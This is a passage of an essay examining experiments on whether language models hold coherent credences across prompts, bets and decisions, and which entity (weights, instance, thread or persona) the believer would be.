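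Some conflicts are due to chance, since a model samples its answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measured how often models contradict themselves when asked exactly the same question several times, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on a narrow task often did, on subjects that included introspection and AI safety. An access table can't explain those contradictions, because the prompt, and so the choice condition, was the same each time.

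Studies of probability judgements ask related questions and check the answers against the axioms. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather in 2025 and half about politics. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models for the probability of each event, of both together, of at least one, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these two:

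P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first sum has as many terms added as subtracted, and the second has one more added than subtracted. In people's judgments, sums of the first kind are close to zero on average, while sums of the second kind are too high. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models, with smaller errors in the larger models.

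They suggest an explanation that begins with coherent probabilities. In a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler, a person who has to estimate a probability draws a few samples from a coherent underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior, a starting assumption about θ that treats high and low values alike. With *N* samples and a prior of strength β, the average answer is

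average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight samples and β = 1, this pulls every answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The underlying probabilities satisfy both rules. The answers satisfy the first, because 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.50 is zero, but they break the second, because 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 is 0.10 instead of zero. The answers would also pass the negation test, since an underlying 0.70 for not-A becomes 0.66, and 0.34 and 0.66 sum to 1. An experimenter who checked only claims and their negations would therefore miss the distortion.

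These results rule out a coherent belief that the model reports accurately, but they are compatible with all five readings. Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation in which the model has a coherent belief but reports it unevenly. They admit that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the answers about as well. The results also don't show that an informative belief lies behind the answers, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would get zero for the first sum and 0.5 for the second.

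### One conversation or several

Whether a model obeys the axioms also depends on whether it can see its other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, elicited probabilities for forecasting questions, such as whether a coming *Spider-Man* film will score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each:

- The same event, described in different words, should have the same probability.
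- The probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes should sum to 1.
- An event should be at least as probable as any event that implies it.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, models' answers broke the requirement in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. When all of a scenario's questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

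We would expect this if each conversation had its own believer, coherent in itself but in disagreement with the others. Filbry and colleagues similarly conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but lack a persistent common representation. Yet one believer with noisy reports could produce the same results. Its answers could still agree within a conversation, because a model that has already written 0.6 for one of two outcomes can get 0.4 for the other by subtraction, whatever its credences. The number of violations also doesn't measure their size. Answers of 0.42 and 0.43 for the same event are enough to allow a trader a small certain profit, and ordinary variation between conversations could easily produce a gap of that size.

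The result counts against a simple version of the fragmented reading, in which the access table has a single row for all requests for a probability. These prompts all make that kind of request, so the answers should cohere across conversations. To explain the violations, a defender would have to blame noise or give different forecasting questions different rows.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models obey the law of total probability. Under this law, if a patient has a 50% chance of hypertension, and his chance of kidney disease is 40% if he has it and 20% if he doesn't, his overall chance of kidney disease must be 30%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. The incoherence that persisted was specific to particular items, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answers were wrong about the world. If the type of prompt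 selected the belief state, incoherence should vary with the type of prompt. Incoherence about particular items looks more like patchy knowledge, which one incoherent credence function describes at least as well as several fragments.

### Checking a model's updates against its own numbers

Other experiments test whether a model changes its credence by the right amount when it gets new evidence. One method uses the model's own numbers as the standard, so that ignorance of the subject can't cause a mismatch. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of four hypotheses was, and how likely the evidence would be if each were true. They combined these numbers using Bayes' theorem and measured how far the result was from the probabilities the model gave after seeing the evidence. The two didn't consistently agree.

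Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with records from a diabetes dataset. They showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient would count as diabetic, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They took the probabilities from the model's choice between the letters T and F. The average squared difference between the model's later probability and the one calculated from its other answers was 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the rest. A squared difference of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to a gap of 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the later probability also predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the earlier one, despite the additional measurements.

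Mismatches like these are hard to attribute to a particular belief state, because they involve at least three numbers (the starting credence, the likelihood of the evidence and the final credence) and any of them could be wrong. The mismatches could come from one incoherent credence function, a coherent belief that the model reports badly, or separate fragments used for different kinds of question.

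The models in the diabetes test also had to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to calculate, which seems to matter a great deal. Filbry and colleagues had models identify an animal through yes-or-no questions, and compared the models' credences with those implied by their own judgements of each answer. Without reasoning, the credences were far from the implied values after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Size also seems to help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained-only models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following the theorem. A failure that disappears when the model can write out its working is better evidence of a limit on computation than of a second belief state.

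Another test is whether a model's belief stays steady as its context grows. This is hard to measure with ordinary questions, since a model may change its answer because it has spotted a mistake. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so the model has no error to fix. They found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors, so the number of logical errors can't be used to measure how divided a model's beliefs are.

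A model's own earlier answers can also change its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models generated a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question, and their probabilities drifted early in the series, although they had learned nothing about the subject from their own guesses. A coherent believer shouldn't expect new information to move her credence in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved it already. The drift therefore counts against a coherent belief that responds only to evidence about the question. But the models could have been responding to evidence about the text, since an answer that has already appeared three times in a text is likely to appear again.

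### Bets against a stated probability

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on the probabilities they give. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, elicited each model's probability, then described a betting market on the same question and its current odds. They told the model that the market was fair and that it should bet in line with its beliefs. To check that the models understood betting, the researchers first tried simple cases such as a fair coin, which most models handled correctly.

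On the real questions, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. The direction of a model's bets changed little when Pal and colleagues switched the goal from maximising average winnings to maximising the average logarithm of winnings, which favours smaller stakes. The correlation between bet directions under the two goals was about 85 to 90%.

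Betting on the wrong side is stronger evidence of a conflict than the invented kidney bets, because caution can't explain it. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% when the market's is 45%. A cautious bettor might bet little or nothing on the event, but wouldn't bet against it. Deferring to the market doesn't explain it either. If the model moved halfway towards the market, to 52.5%, it should still bet on the event, and if it adopted the market's 45%, neither side would offer an expected profit. Betting against the event makes sense only if the model's credence is below 45%.

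Still, the stable bets may not express a belief. A model that took "fair" to mean that the odds were correct would have no reason to prefer either side, and might follow a habit, such as always backing the favourite, that would produce equally stable bets. An experimenter could test for this by changing the market's odds while keeping the question the same. The model's credence may also really be 40% and its statement an exaggeration, which would be one belief reported unevenly. Smolin and Wilder, and Yamin and colleagues, have methods that bear on this possibility. The bets alone rule out none of the five readings, but they make it unlikely that the model has a single credence that it states accurately and that the mismatches are just noise.

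How much conflict we find also depends on how we measure the model's confidence. Pal and colleagues challenged some of the models' answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept its answer. A consistent model should keep an answer more often when its confidence in it is higher. They scored each model from +1, if it always became more likely to keep its answer as its confidence rose, to −1, if it always became less likely. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B under two measures of confidence.

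| Type of question | Confidence from repeated answers | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what code does | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| Short factual questions | 0.64 | −0.89 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| School mathematics | 0.78 | 0.99 |

On short factual questions, the two measures give opposite results on whether Llama kept its confident answers. We need a reason to prefer one measure before we conclude that Llama's behaviour conflicts with its credences. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, scored fairly well on both measures, averaging 0.57 and 0.76.

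Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about probability with how they completed passages. The models did well on the questions, but when the same information appeared in a passage, the probabilities they gave to the next words often differed greatly from the true chances. Irrelevant details, including earlier events that were independent of the outcome, affected these probabilities.

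Mondal and colleagues have found a practical problem, because text generated from such probabilities will contain errors that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Their finding is weaker evidence about belief, because a completion, like the continuations in Li and colleagues' coin experiments, may reflect what usually comes next in a text rather than the model's view of the chances. A model with one coherent credence about coins could therefore produce both results.

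### When a model answers a different question

One apparent failure of models to keep track of beliefs was largely a misunderstanding of the task. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reported that models often treat a user's false belief as an error to correct. For example, if a user writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether she believes this, the right answer is yes, but a model may answer that the capital is Canberra.

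*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) repeated this kind of test with nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose". The weakness was much smaller for some expressions and absent for others. The models tended to check whether the claim was true instead of tracking what the user believed. When they were told not to check facts, their accuracy on false claims rose from 51% to 88%, while a prompt that encouraged checking made them worse. In their written reasoning, they also checked the claim in 38.5% of cases where they were asked only what the user believed.

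These experiments concern the user's beliefs, not the model's, so they don't directly support or exclude any of the five readings. But they suggest another possible explanation when a small change in wording changes the answer. The new wording may lead the model to answer a different question, in which case both answers may be correct and there is no conflict to explain.

Misunderstanding could explain some of the bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment, where a remark about a fair market might have changed how the models interpreted the task. An experimenter could test this by omitting the remark or by asking the model for its own probability immediately before it bets. But misunderstanding doesn't explain the reversal curse well, because "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is hard to misread, and GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact when it was in the prompt.

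## Can a single degree of belief predict a model's answers across prompts?

Most experiments so far test whether pairs of answers conflict. People's answers conflict too, yet we predict one another fairly well by working out what each of us believes. Smolin and Wilder therefore measured how much of a model's behaviour an observer can predict from a single number per case. The observer infers this number, which they call a latent belief, from some of the model's answers and uses it to predict the others. If one number predicts nearly all of the model's behaviour, dividing its beliefs into separate fragments would explain little more.

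The number has to work as a belief would, though. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, an essay about the project, Wilder points out that we can make sense of any behaviour if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. A single number can also encode any set of answers if we may interpret it however we like. For example, someone could write sixteen yes-or-no answers as the digits of 0.1011001110100101 and read them all back. So Smolin and Wilder use two conditions from Yamin and colleagues to restrict how the latent belief may relate to each answer.

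### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Yamin and colleagues asked whether a model's stated probability could be the real credence of a roughly rational agent, whatever its goals. But they required the value of an action to depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill, not on the patient's other details. Without this restriction, we could explain any decision by supposing that the agent likes making it about that patient.

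Sufficiency requires that, among patients with the same stated probability, the agent's choices don't help predict who is ill. This condition is too weak by itself, since an agent that stated random probabilities and made random choices would satisfy it.

Monotonicity means that as the probability of illness rises, the agent's choices move towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. If the only options are to test or not to test, the chance of testing must never fall as the credence rises. The models in this experiment had three options, because they could also decline to make a diagnosis. For each action *a*, let d_a be its value if the patient is ill minus its value if he is well, and let q_a(p) be the chance that the agent chooses it at credence *p*. The condition is then

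Σ q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) × d_a whenever p < p′

The experimenter doesn't have to know the values of d_a. She searches for any values that make the sum rise with the stated probability. If none exist, the model fails.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both conditions if and only if its probabilities and choices are exactly what some near-rational agent with those credences would produce. They compare passing to a failed attempt to falsify a report, since a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also pass.

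They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients in each. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, they trained a statistical predictor of illness on the probabilities each model stated, then added the model's decisions as an input. Adding the decisions reduced the predictor's squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease, it ranged from 10% to 22% across the models and was largest for DeepSeek.

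Monotonicity held up better. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly satisfied it, six were borderline, and only Llama's decisions about children with fevers clearly violated it, by a small margin.

A model can fail the sufficiency test even if a single set of credences guides both its statements and its decisions, because it may report those credences imprecisely. Suppose its credences that two patients are ill are 0.27 and 0.33. If it rounds both to 0.3 when asked but treats only the second patient, its decisions depend on a difference that its statements omit.

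Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probabilities again, this time warning the models that they would be scored by squared error. GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed their answers about as much as they did when asked the original question twice, while Llama changed its answers more. All the models typically violated the law of total probability by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. So a model's decisions can be consistent with the probability it gives for each claim even though its probabilities for different claims are inconsistent with each other.

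### A hidden number behind every answer

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including a stated probability, as an imperfect reading of the latent belief. They give each case a number *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen a patient, the chance of a yes is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each prompt. Together they determine the threshold, which is the value of *z* at which the model is as likely to say yes as no. β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that threshold. Here are two invented models that both have a threshold of 10%:

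| Latent belief *z* | Chance of a yes if β = 0.3 | Chance of a yes if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 3% |
| 5% | 44% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 94% |

Because β is positive, a higher latent belief always makes a yes more likely, as monotonicity requires. Smolin and Wilder also assume that once we know *z*, learning one answer doesn't help us predict another. This is a form of sufficiency, since *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common.

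We assume that when the prompt asks for a probability, the stated number varies from run to run but averages *z*. Without this assumption, *z* would only rank the cases, and we couldn't compare it with a threshold of 10%. The assumption also means that the latent belief can't differ systematically from what the model states. If a model's bets are consistently more cautious than its estimates, the difference appears in the threshold for bets and doesn't change *z*.

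### Sixteen prompts per case

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each.

- In kidney disease screening, the models read short profiles of real patients from a US health survey, like that of the 70-year-old man.
- In Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the models read transcripts of games between leading language models. They judged whether a particular player was a werewolf, using only what one of the innocent players could see.
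- In social science, they read the materials of a survey experiment and predicted which of two groups would give the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read a news item about either rising share prices or Verizon's mobile network, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared in the past year.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers in response to 16 prompts. Three concerned probability, and asked for a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. One asked for a decision without giving any stakes. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated rules or payoffs, in matched sets of three:

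| Act if the probability is at least | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Points gained if the bet wins, against 1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 |

Each row presents the same choice to anyone who cares only about average results. If a model behaves differently across a row, the framing (how the prompt presents the decision) must have had some effect.

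They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and fitted the equations separately for each model in each domain. They set aside about a fifth of the cases for testing. For these cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

### How much one number predicts

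They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction ranks correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. The weaker models' choices still tended to follow the latent belief, but only loosely, like those of the invented model with a β of 0.3.

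So far, the observer had seen the model answer each type of prompt before, although not for the case in question. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one equation for all three framings:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 10% for a bet that gains 9 points, and α and β are the same for every framing. They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third, or did the same with domains. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. For less capable models, accuracy was much lower in that case than in the easier test.

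Smolin and Wilder also compared predictions based only on a model's stated probability with predictions based on every answer except the one being predicted. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the larger set of answers gave. For example, if the larger set gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.88, the improvements over chance (0.50) would be 0.40 and 0.38, so the stated probability would recover 95%. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

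Smolin and Wilder then let the latent belief consist of two numbers instead of one, so that if a model's bets followed a separate belief, the second number could represent it. They predicted each answer from the other 15, which for a bet included three other bets on the same patient. The predictions were almost exactly as accurate as before, and more flexible curves linking *z* to the answers didn't help either. This suggests that the weaker models' answers are unpredictable because they are noisy, not because a second belief guides some of them, though the test is less direct than comparing one latent belief with an access table that has several rows.

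Smolin and Wilder also tested whether decisions contained information about the truth beyond what was in the latent belief, as Yamin and colleagues had done with stated probabilities. For highly capable models, the remaining dependence between decisions and the truth averaged less than 5% of the outcome's base rate. This test is easier to pass than the one with stated probabilities, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking.

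### Caution or a lower credence?

Even if the strongest models have one belief per case, they might not apply it in the same way under every framing. Smolin and Wilder test this by comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. Of the three models they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra had thresholds close to the instructed ones under all three framings. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

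It is tempting to see the higher threshold as a sign of a separate, lower credence for betting. But a dislike of losses could explain it too, as in the kidney case, and for bets like these the two explanations match exactly. Suppose that losing a point is λ times as bad for the model as gaining one is good. It should accept a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 when z × r > (1 − z) × λ, or equivalently when

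z/(1 − z) > λ/r

Suppose instead that the model values points evenly, but its odds of disease are λ times lower when it bets than when it gives an estimate. It should accept a bet when its betting odds exceed 1/*r*, which gives the same inequality. Bets of this kind therefore can't distinguish the two cases, whatever the patient or stakes.

The invented kidney model states 30% and bets as though the probability were 10%, so λ is about 3.86. If its odds fell by the same factor for every patient, or if it gave losses that much more weight, Smolin and Wilder would find these thresholds:

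| Gain if the patient is ill | Instructed threshold | Threshold if λ = 3.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | 65.9% |
| 4 points | 20% | 49.1% |
| 9 points | 10% | 30.0% |
| 19 points | 5% | 16.9% |

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that different losses can explain the same choice if the probabilities also change. Its procedure for inferring a model's values therefore asks the model for a probability and treats the answer as the model's belief. This convention is reasonable, but it attributes any mismatch between the model's stated probabilities and its choices to the model's values. Smolin and Wilder's equations have the same effect, because the stated probabilities fix the scale of *z*.

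A dislike of losses would also explain why the bets differ from the other decisions. A bet sets a possible gain against a possible loss, so giving losses more weight raises the threshold for taking it. The prompts about missed cases and false alarms present both mistakes as losses, so the extra weight applies equally to both and the threshold doesn't change. Comparing bets with decisions about harms therefore can't rule out a general dislike of losses.

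The wording of the bets might also encourage caution. The model has to say whether it would "recommend accepting this bet", and a model trained to be careful with advice might recommend a bet on whether somebody has kidney disease only if the bet is favorable by a good margin. Its values would then depend on the prompt, which an access table can represent, but its credence in the disease wouldn't.

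How much caution we have to assume also matters. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it that pays 2 to 1. Caution explains the refusal only if the model weights losses more than three times as heavily as gains. That isn't absurd, but the explanation becomes less natural as the required ratio grows.

Caution also can't change how a model ranks its patients. Suppose a model gives one patient a 20% chance of being ill and another a 40% chance, and reliably accepts a bet that the first is ill while refusing the same bet on the second. No weighting of losses can explain this, because a model willing to risk a point at 20% should also be willing at 40%. The model must either be using different information when it bets or have preferences that depend on something about the patients other than their illness.

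High concordance is therefore stronger evidence about credence than the thresholds are. If bets and estimates rank the patients in nearly the same order, a separate betting credence could differ from the stated one only by being consistently higher or lower. The invented model could have such a difference for every patient and still get a perfect concordance score. We can rule this out only if the thresholds also match, as they nearly did for GPT-5.6 Terra. One credence per case is then enough to explain both its estimates and its decisions in these domains. For the weaker models, the shifted thresholds could reflect a difference in either credence or caution.

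### When the payoffs change the estimate

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability again at the moment of decision, using 200 cases from 20 domains. In one case, the model must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has failed every course in two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

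They first asked for the probability five times without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same facts with a decision and its payoffs, and asked for both a probability and a choice. This separates two kinds of mistake:

- The stated probability may change when the payoffs appear, although the evidence is the same.
- The choice may not fit the probability that the model gives alongside it.

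When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Changing the payoffs also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after allowing for sampling variation. Written reasoning helped the more capable models apply the payoffs, and for three of them, only 5 to 8% of choices then contradicted the stated probability. But even with reasoning, the payoffs moved every model's stated probability by at least 10 points.

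Caution doesn't explain these movements, because an agent that dislikes losses has no reason to change its estimate of how likely a student is to drop out. This is fairly direct evidence that small models' stated credence depends on whether the prompt includes a decision, as an access table with separate rows for estimates and decisions would predict. But the models may have treated the payoffs as evidence, for instance by assuming that nobody would set such a high penalty for missing a dropout unless the danger were real. The published measure gives the size of the movements but not their direction, so it can't show whether higher stakes raised the estimates. Telling the models that the payoffs were random would help here too.

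Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original estimates and choose accordingly. When the trained models answered without reasoning, the payoffs moved their estimates by only 2 to 12 points. Framings absent from training added at most 2 points to that shift. The models generalised less well when applying the payoffs. When training had left out a whole class of payoff descriptions, they still chose against their stated probability 16 to 43% of the time. An interpretationist could say that training had replaced two rows with something close to one. It seems simpler to say that the models hadn't learned to ignore payoffs when making an estimate, and that a fairly small amount of training taught them to.

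### What the prompts had in common

Every prompt in Smolin and Wilder's experiment contained the same facts about the case, so the models could work out each patient's risk from his age, weight and medical history without recalling a fact from training. A model could therefore do very well in this experiment and still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The prompts also didn't vary the language, assign the model different personas or place a long conversation before the question. A single latent belief could fit all 16 answers even if the same model would give quite different estimates in Catalan or after reading a political book.

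They also all asked for reasoning before the answer. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, reasoning removed most of the difference between answers to evidence presented as a list and answers to evidence presented as totals. It may have had a similar effect here by letting a model write down an estimate and then compare it with the threshold. Users often get answers without reasoning, and those answers may be less consistent.

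Shared facts can produce agreement without a shared belief. Two competent doctors who read the same 500 profiles would rank the patients in much the same order, so one doctor's estimates would predict the other's decisions quite well. A useful comparison would predict each model's decisions from a different model's stated probabilities. If these predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the model's own probabilities, the high concordance would mostly reflect the information in the profiles. In a related experiment, Smolin and Wilder branch a model's reasoning and compare the branches, but the experiment concerns which entity has the belief.

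The decisions were also simple, since each was made once, had two options and depended on one unknown fact. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other kinds of task. They asked about only one event per case, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model's credences in related events obey the probability axioms. *Dutch Books for Language Models* tested this and found that the amount of incoherence depended on the details of the prompt even when the events stayed the same. Random variation doesn't explain this, since 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. A model could have one stable credence in each event, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest, and still lose money to a trader who combined bets on several of them.

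Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all 16 of a model's answers followed the required format. GPT-5.6 Terra lost no cases, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 37.0% of the Werewolf cases and 20.2% of the social science ones. Even a low error rate could cause losses this large. If each answer independently had a 2.8% chance of being unreadable, about 37% of cases would be lost. But the cases hard enough to make a model break the format may also be the ones where its answers agree least. If so, Llama is less coherent than its scores suggest, and the gap between weak and strong models is wider than reported.

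## Do the differing answers belong to one believer, several or none?

Lewis's conflicting maps of Princeton were fragments of one mind because the man on the train was the same man who had stood on Nassau Street. Saying the same of a language model's differing answers needs an argument, and an access table can't provide it. An access table for a medical practice could have one row for the days when Dr Ames is on duty and another for the days when Dr Bose is. It would predict the practice's diagnoses well, even though they come from two doctors who disagree rather than from one divided believer.

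So if the invented kidney model states a probability of 30% but bets as though it were 10%, we need a reason to think its two answers are more closely connected than the two doctors' answers are. Whether there is such a reason depends partly on what we take the believer to be.

### The weights, the hardware or the conversation

The weights are the obvious candidate, since every conversation with a model uses the same ones. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to something tied to a single conversation instead. He calls its states "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three objections to treating the model itself as the one we talk to:

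- A model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere.
- It doesn't change in the course of a conversation.
- It behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent description fits it.

The third objection is weak against someone who defends fragmented belief, because they expect an agent to be coherent only within each choice condition. If the objection were strong, it would count against Lewis too.

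The second is stronger. Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if she can change her mind about it when given strong counter-evidence, and a model's weights don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that models do learn from the text of a conversation. But this learning happens in the network's temporary activity, and they allow that what the weights store may not count as belief by Helton's standard. If Helton is right, the believer is the model as it runs in a conversation.

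A particular computer is a poor candidate for the believer, because a provider may send one message in a conversation to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. An instance doesn't depend on any one machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay that discusses Chalmers's view, compares an instance to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though computers around the world maintain it. Providers can also switch to a different model partway through a conversation. Chalmers wants the believer to survive the switch, so he settles on what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each continue the conversation from the last.

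Goldstein and Lederman also favour instances in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), starting from interpretationism. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their test, an entity has a mind if we can predict it well by giving it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. A model's behaviour across all its conversations is too varied to pass this test. An instance does better because most try to be helpful, honest and harmless while pursuing whatever goals the prompt sets.

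Suppose each conversation has its own believer. If the request for an estimate and the offer of a bet come in separate conversations, the 30% and the 10% belong to different believers and don't need to be reconciled. But an instance that has read only the patient's profile will answer 30% if the next message asks for a probability, and bet at 10% if the next message offers a bet. It already has both dispositions, as Lewis did about Nassau Street. A defender could say that each message creates a new believer, but then no believer could learn anything from a message. Assigning a believer to each conversation therefore explains how two conversations can disagree, but not the conflict within each one.

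Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even through one conversation. He thinks successive steps of the computation share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little to make them one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses intermediate results from its earlier steps. When Llama 3 70B produces the 101st token of a text, it draws on the previous 100 tokens through 64,000 separate channels. Some of the information passed along such channels resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, and it steered the line towards that word.

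If the provider replaced Claude with another model in the middle of the line, the new model would reread the transcript, compute its own results and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds where Chalmers's thread has one. If the provider only moved the conversation to another server, the same model would rebuild nearly the same results from the transcript. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's view that the instance persists, but it also partly supports Birch, because the transcript and the weights already determine everything in the stored results.

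### Forking a line of reasoning

An experimenter can create two instances with a common past by copying a conversation and continuing each copy separately. Smolin and Wilder did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they asked each model to reason about the unknown fact, such as whether a player was the werewolf, without telling it to settle on a number. They sampled several passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability several times after each one, which gave them 25 answers per case from each model.

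They then calculated how much of the variation within a case was due to the reasoning:

share = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance after the same passage)

Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half the variance in a model's answers about one patient. If those answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, keeping the reasoning the same would reduce it to about 7.

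That figure doesn't measure how large the disagreements were. A model whose answers all fell between 28% and 32% could have the same share as one whose answers ran from 10% to 60%. After each passage, Smolin and Wilder also gave the model the 16 prompts from their main experiment and used some of its answers to predict the others. Predictions based on answers that followed a different passage about the same case generally still beat chance, but those based on answers that followed the same passage were usually better, and sometimes much better.

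Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish between them. But the similarity may not come from the weights, since all the instances had read the same facts about the case.

The instances do differ, but their differences aren't evidence of fragmented belief, because they all received the same prompt. Their reasoning diverged by chance, as a doctor's might if she thought about a hard case on two occasions. But the doctor can remember her first conclusion when she reaches her second, whereas copies of a model can run at the same time, reach opposite conclusions and act on them without either learning what the other decided. It seems natural to say that there was one believer before the copies diverged and two afterward.

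### Believers as characters

One conversation can also seem to contain more than one believer. People email Chalmers to say that their long conversations with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, which he calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues produced something similar by gradually asking a model to focus on its own experience. Lu and colleagues had already recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles. This activity varied mainly along a line from the usual assistant, near roles such as teacher and librarian, to characters such as ghosts and demons. During the conversation, the model's activity moved steadily away from the assistant's end. When the researchers blocked this movement, the model stopped talking like Aura.

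Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character of this kind, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that a model can return to. They propose two ways personas might divide up minds.

- On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other.
- On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona. Everyone who talks to Aura on the same model is talking to the same Aura.

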